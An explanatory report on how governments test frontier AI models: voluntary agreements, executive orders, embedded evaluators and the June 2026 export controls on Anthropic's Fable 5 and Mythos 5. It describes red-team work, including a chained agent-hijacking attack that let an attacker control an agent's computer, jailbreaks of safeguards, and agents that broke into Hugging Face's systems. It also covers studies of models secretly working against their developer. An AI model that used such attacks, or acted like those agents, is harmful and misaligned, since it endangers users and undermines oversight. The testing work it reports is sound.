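# Voluntary or statutory government testing of frontier AI models, and the predictability developers need

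## What is government testing of a frontier AI model, and what would make it predictable?

In government testing of a frontier AI model, a public body examines what the model can do and how well its developer has guarded it against misuse. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, which laws define by computing power, revenue or measured capability. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer offers the model to outside users. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have opened their models to such testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with the US government in May 2026.

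Most of this testing requires the developer's consent, and the terms of that consent affect the developer's planning. Companies plan AI launches months ahead, around product releases and customer deployments, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. A review of unknown length or consequence therefore disrupts those releases and deployments as well as the launch date.

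### From the end of training to public release

Once a model has been trained on data, the developer's own staff are the first to test it. They measure what it can do and add safeguards (further training, filters and access rules) that stop people from using it for harmful tasks. A government can get involved even at this stage. Under the June 2026 US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may ask federal agencies whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning roughly one with sufficiently advanced cyber capabilities.

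Outsiders also test models, some of them private firms. In December 2026 the companies behind a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a developer can limit what a private evaluator sees, or drop the evaluator altogether, as the Associated Press described in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory reviews, says private testers also lack the capacity and the security clearances to stand in for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The point about clearances seems right, because some of what an evaluator would want to know about real attacks and real weapons is secret.

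*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency, reports that developers frequently give government evaluators models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models shows what a person could do after getting past the safeguards, while testing the finished model shows how hard it is to get past them. An evaluator who tested only the finished model could mistake a capable model with weak safeguards for one with little capability.

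If the results are alarming but the model is useful, the developer may next release it to trusted partners, selected organisations that get access before the general public. This gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities without human help. On 2 June 2026 it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries while still holding back a general release, TechTarget reported. A government can help choose the partners, as the American order provides. The order's period of government access, up to 30 days, also comes before this partner stage. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that press accounts misread the text when they placed the period before public release.

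Governments can also test a model after its public release, and NIST's agreements provide for this. Later testing is useful because users find new ways around the safeguards and developers connect the model to new tools. A government can go further and force a model off the market, as the United States did to two Anthropic models in June 2026 using export controls. This is less effective if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may already have a copy.

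### What the testers look for, and who they are

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as mass job displacement. Government evaluators concentrate on misuse and loss of control, which is sensible because nobody can measure job displacement by testing one unreleased model.

Evaluators test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, either alone or while assisting a user. In biology and chemistry, they test how much the model adds to what a malicious person could already do with a library and a search engine. They test safeguards separately, by trying to persuade or trick the model into helping with harmful requests.

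Loss of human control is harder to define. US agencies offered a definition in October 2026, in guidance on "control incidents", which occur when one or more AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* stresses the word "uninstructed". The definition covers an agent that departs from its task unprompted, but not one that follows a command planted by an attacker. Testing for this requires checking the agent's steps as well as its answers. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent may book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who reads the entire record of steps will notice.

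Four public bodies matter most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST, tests models under agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because a presidential order of 29 September 2026, announced in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also works by agreement with developers and has about eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems, has a newer role. Under the June order, its director decides which models count as covered. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under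 EU law, so it does not depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

### Agreement, order or statute

The legal form of a testing arrangement settles much of what a developer can count on.

| | Voluntary agreement | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can impose it? | Nobody; agency and developer both have to agree | The president alone, within powers that existing law already gives | The legislature |
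| Who can end it? | Either side, on the agreement's terms | The president or any successor | The legislature |
| What follows refusal? | No legal penalty | No penalty unless an existing law supplies one | Whatever the act lays down |
| Can a court review it? | Seldom, because there is no binding decision | Only so far as other law allows | Usually, on terms the act can widen or narrow |

An executive order is much weaker than a statute. Just Security argues that a president could not lawfully create a compulsory permit for AI models without a statute behind it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Section 3(c) of the June order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer still waiting for an answer on day 31 could not sue under it.

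Executive orders are also easy to revoke. President Biden signed an order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Voluntary agreements can outlast a change of president, but their terms can change. CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's directives. The people who run the tests can also change without a vote in Congress. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information.

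Developers can legally refuse testing, but they may not be free to do so in practice. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Others doubt that a large developer could. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the AI security firm EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that voluntary steps often become "a market expectation", especially for companies that sell to government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the American framework voluntary "in name only". Its main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. The timing is suggestive, and OpenAI has confirmed the request, but the think tank is inferring that the company acted out of fear of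 being treated like Anthropic.

A statute can remove that ambiguity by stating the duty and the penalty, but it is slow to pass. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access before release, reached the House only on 10 November 2026 and was in committee a week later.

### Testing without approval

A government may test a model without having the power to block it, as is the case with CAISI. CAISI reports its results to the developer and to other agencies, and NIST describes the changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements". A developer that disagrees with CAISI's findings can release the model anyway.

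Both arrangements exist in other industries. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet those standards and do not need the agency's approval before selling a new model. A drug company does need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. People in Washington who speak of "an FDA for AI" mean this kind of approval, which section 3(c) of the June order rejects.

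The two functions are still closely related. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the same section sets up a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a compulsory regime would need. Once officials can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a legislature has only to attach a consequence to crossing it. That prospect worries the James Madison Institute, which expects any regulatory choke point to become a tool of political power. It prefers that developers share notable new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which requires no new law.

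A government can also block a model without testing it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June action against Anthropic on the grounds that it was based on no formal test or agreed threshold. So a developer cannot assume that cooperating with every evaluation protects it from a ban, and a government that wants to reassure developers has to settle more than how it will run its tests.

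### Five questions to ask beforehand

No agency or statute defines predictability for this field. A working definition is that a regime is predictable to the extent that a developer can answer five questions before it submits a model:

1. Does the regime cover my model?
2. How long will the review take?
3. What will the evaluators test the model against?
4. What can follow from the result?
5. Can the government reopen the decision after release?

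Developers can most easily foresee whether a model will be covered when the rule is based on inputs, because they know before training starts roughly how much computing power they will use. A capability threshold follows the danger more closely, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. If the threshold is also classified, as it is under the American order, the developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

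For timing to be predictable, a developer needs to know how many days testing can take, what starts that period, what can stop it, and whether a missed deadline means the developer may release the model or must wait. The American order limits how long the government can have early access, but Just Security found it unclear what happens when that period ends.

Knowing the subjects tested and the pass mark might be enough for a developer to plan. The government need not publish the tasks themselves, since a developer could then train its model to pass them, and some tasks would be useful to an attacker. The results must lead to a decision, which could be clearance, conditions, a longer period in which only trusted partners have access, or refusal. The developer will want to know who makes that decision and whether that person has to give reasons.

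No responsible government could promise never to reopen its assessment of a model, because one that looked safe in June may look different in September, after users have had time to work on it. But a government can commit in advance to the grounds for reopening, the notice it will give and who will decide. Without that commitment, the uncertainty spreads to customers, as Transformer wrote of the June action.

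In late July 2026, as the White House was completing its testing framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the meaning of "frontier model" and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open matters. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the unknowns. A developer that has seen the document may be able to answer some of the five questions above, but a newcomer to the market probably cannot.

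Predictable testing can still be very harsh. A law could answer all five questions while holding back every model above a published score for six months of tests and refusing any that failed. An informal arrangement can let nearly every model through and still be unpredictable, because officials remain free to change their minds. Developers don't need to know the result in advance for testing to be predictable, and the test would be pointless if they did.

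Gottheimer's bill is stricter than the American framework because access would be compulsory, yet its timing is easier to plan around. According to MeriTalk, the bill provides for a 30-day review with one possible 30-day extension, and a developer could deploy if the government did not finish in time. The outcome is harder to plan around, because deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which a developer would learn only once the review was under way.

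## How do voluntary testing partnerships work, and how reliable have they been?

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements of this kind with the US government in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. In return, it would work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer. NIST did not define a "major" model or say how long before release access would begin. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding.

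The testing continued after the administration that set it up left office. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role largely unchanged. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five as all the major American frontier developers, although that leaves out Meta.

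The 2026 agreements allow access to models before and after release, as well as tests in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons and attacks. Staff from other agencies may take part, and NIST says they regularly send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. Officials outside CAISI's small staff may therefore see unreleased models.

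NIST's announcements of 2024 and 2026 contain no terms on confidentiality or on what the government may publish. CAISI published reports on some AI systems and then suddenly stopped. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A developer that submits a model can expect to learn the results, but it has no public rule for predicting whether its customers and competitors will learn them too. CAISI is looking for technical ways to protect secrets during a test. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement for secure AI evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation between organisations.

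### Britain's institute

Alder reported in FedScoop that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute. A developer that lets one government test a model may therefore be sharing information with both. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, so they can publish detailed findings when everyone involved is willing.

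The British arrangement is vulnerable to pressure from other governments, and neither UK AISI nor the developers can fix that. The Trump administration asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, and later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October 2026 carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on the newspaper's reporting. If it is right, a request from the US government was enough to suspend cooperation between a willing tester and willing developers.

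### A joint evaluation in 2025

Both institutes worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a web browser and a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* in September 2025. Early access helped CAISI's engineers understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released product with its protections in place.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in an OpenAI agent. The flaws looked useless at first because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed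 the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

UK AISI studied a different danger, the use of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it versions of the models that would comply with harmful requests, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could attack one layer at a time. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and further trained the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

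This is a good result for voluntary testing because the testers found real weaknesses and the developer had the information and motive to fix them. The account is OpenAI's own, but NIST (2025) also credited the two institutes' work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, CAISI found its two flaws in a product that people were already using, which is a reason for partnerships to include access after release. Readers of a company's account also cannot tell whether it left other weaknesses unfixed.

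### Have companies kept their promises?

ChatGPT Agent is a single case that the developer chose to publicise. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) made a broader check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments made to the Biden White House from July 2023, which included outside testing, security and public reporting. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored about 13%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

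The method cannot distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work without disclosing it. This matters most for the security of model weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures. But the 2023 commitments were meant to reassure the public, and they do little to achieve that if outsiders cannot check whether companies kept them. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way others can verify.

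A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much discretion loosely worded commitments leave to companies. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card, a short account of its testing and limits, about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google denied this and said that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. Its reply addressed whether outsiders had tested the model, but much of the complaint was about when they got access and when the public was told. Companies that accepted the Seoul commitments agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", with no deadline for giving testers access. Google could therefore defend itself without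 showing that any outside tester had finished before the launch.

Signing an agreement with a government is also weak evidence of a company's wider conduct. xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, and two months later it received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The same index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. The grades are reviewers' judgments published by a group that campaigns on AI risk, so the exact ranks deserve less weight than the gap between the two companies, both of which had agreed to government testing.

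### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump added another set of voluntary promises in September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. He published the one-page document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

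Each company promised to run "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and to give an internal team the power to implement them. It also promised to bring in an outside auditor to evaluate both, and to have a committee of independent board members oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The auditor therefore mainly examines the company's procedures. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models carefully without ever trying, as CAISI or UK AISI would, to make one of them help with a cyberattack. Testing also has limits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both the companies and outside evaluators say the science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

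The accord has no penalty clause, but a public promise can have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls when none does, the FTC could argue that the statement misled customers about something that mattered to them. It would usually seek an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and could ask for fines if the company later broke that order.

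FTC deception cases work best for promises that are easy to check, such as the signatories' later commitment to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, since the FTC would have to prove that the controls fell short of a standard nobody has written. A deception case also doesn't get a dangerous model tested before release.

Cato likes the accord's flexibility, especially that companies can choose auditors without a government licence. It objects that the accord sets out companies' duties clearly but leaves out the government's. No agency is responsible for deciding whether controls are robust. A company cannot tell whether a clean audit protects it from legal action, or whether a failure would lead to a fine or to an export ban like the one Anthropic faced in June. If the FTC sued, other agencies might impose their own penalties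 before the case ended. Cato adds that a new developer that never signed may have no duties, and that smaller firms had no say in a document that courts might one day treat as the industry standard.

The objection is strong, and it also applies to CAISI's agreements. A developer can learn from the accord what to build inside its own company, but it can't predict what officials will do with an audit report. AP reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

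### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious promise the same month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. An ordinary outside tester receives a model and sends back results, but these embedded evaluators would work inside the company, where they could watch training, talk to staff and have a chance of finding out why a model misbehaved. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

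But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and the talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but it would keep the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

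An investigation earlier in the year shows why these terms matter. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, visited OpenAI to study how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, a pressure that can arise without any threat from the company.

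Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators had argued against such commercial ties. In October Anthropic also gave employee-level access to six people from METR, which has a stronger claim to independence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called this a real step but said that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

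OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, went through the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
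- Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It cannot tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its report. It may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

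This still falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the company limits which staff they may talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which asked for much less than employee-level access. The agreements came weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, some employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

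### The case for voluntary work, and the case against it

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary testing to demonstrate. The first American agreements came ten months after the Biden order that led to the institute's creation, but bills to give the institute a permanent legal basis had not passed by May 2026. A company can also act on a finding immediately, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, without waiting for an agency to finish a formal procedure.

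Trust is harder to measure but probably matters more. OpenAI let UK AISI see how its safeguards worked and switched some of them off, which meant sharing information that could help an attacker. A company is more willing to do that when the tester can't use the results to punish it. A statute could demand the same access, but a company that feared a penalty might well involve its lawyers more and its engineers less. This argument is weaker for embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI fought over publication even with groups that had no power to punish anyone, so the risk of bad publicity was evidently enough to make them cautious.

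Loose terms can also change with the technology. CAISI and the developers wrote the 2026 agreements to be flexible, and classified testing could begin without an act of Congress. But that flexibility also lets either side pull back, and much of the instability so far has come from the government. CAISI's director Collin Burns lost the job four days after starting. According to Tom's Hardware, The Washington Post had reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers told AP that this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the industry. A developer that built a working relationship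 with CAISI in 2024 has had to rebuild it several times.

The companies' main failing is selective access. Developers limit what private evaluators see, and some contracts let them stop evaluators from publishing confidential findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A government body has more standing than a small non-profit, but under a voluntary agreement CAISI also sees only what the developer sends.

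Anthropic's situation in 2026 adds to doubts about how freely developers consent to testing. When it renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called that designation "Orwellian". Nobody has shown that the dispute affected the CAISI talks, but a company in that position would have had a lot to lose by refusing to work with another federal agency.

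OpenAI has worked with CAISI since 2024. On the day the June executive order appeared, it called for a binding national law under which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this position to real concern about safety and also to business interests, since compulsory reviews favour large, wealthy companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Both motives are plausible. A compulsory rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which its own voluntary agreements cannot do.

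## What happened in June 2026, when the US government acted without a settled procedure?

Anthropic and OpenAI were working with CAISI in June 2026, and both showed the government their newest models before release. That month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back three. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, but agencies had until August to set up the testing process it called for, so neither company had a procedure to follow.

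### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending important software, could use it.

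Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The statement does not separate the two governments' conclusions from those of the other testers, so it is evidence that officials had a chance to find problems, but not that they were satisfied.

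Accounts differ on whether officials agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned date several times and heard no objection. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Anthropic, that the government had explicitly approved the release. Explicit approval gives a developer much more to rely on than silence, and a settled procedure would have left a record of which one Anthropic had.

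On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's work, and the NSA concluded that users could get past the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

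According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., three days after their release.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

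Press counts of the suspension's length vary because they use different end points. The export controls lasted 18 days (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, by the count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). The organisations on Lutnick's list waited 14 days for permission to use Mythos 5.

### How a letter to one company caused a worldwide shutdown

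The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. It usually does this through published rules and a list of controlled items, which companies can consult before they sell anything. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment period. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but June 2026 was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

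The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere. The company could apply through a BIS website. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

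None of this prohibited Americans from using Fable 5. But export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore had to block users overseas and also everyone in the country who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of its own engineers. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but it is hard to see what else the company could have done that evening without risking prosecution.

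The legal basis for this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. BIS had said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which involves asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained of this practice. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed-export controls even though a skilled person can reconstruct the original code from it.

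The essay also notes that the rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein was less critical of the government and thought its legal framework plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

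Whoever is right about the law, a developer reading the export rules in May 2026 would have had little reason to think that answering a customer's question counted as an export.

### Two accounts of the dispute

The next day, David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and Amodei had refused either to fix it or to pull the model, Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

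Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It said the vulnerabilities in Amazon's demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

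Most of the public technical evidence supports Anthropic. The company later tested eight other models, several much weaker than Fable 5, and all eight could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But much of this evidence comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparison, gave Moussouris the report and relayed CAISI's verdict. The NSA may have had reasons that it could not publish.

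The two sides also give incompatible accounts of how much warning Anthropic had. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable 5 as a security threat. The supposed refusal is easier to explain, because if Anthropic's staff said they saw nothing serious to fix, officials could reasonably have taken that as a no.

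Officials may also have been worried about who had access to the earlier Mythos Preview. The Washington Post reported that a few weeks before, Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations that were not on the list the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic ended that company's access when asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, but the White House says it threatened export controls at that point. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

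According to a source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), this suspicion was part of the reason for the June letter. Anthropic told Albergotti that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak with the company. If both statements are true, Anthropic spent 12 June answering only one of the government's two objections.

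Fable 5 returned on terms that went well beyond repairing the flaw. Anthropic repaired it by training a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. But in his letter of 30 June, Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's wider commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed, Baran reported.

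Anthropic apparently had to satisfy others besides Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* on Fable 5's expected return, published 15 days into the suspension, reported that other agencies had judged the model safe to release but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

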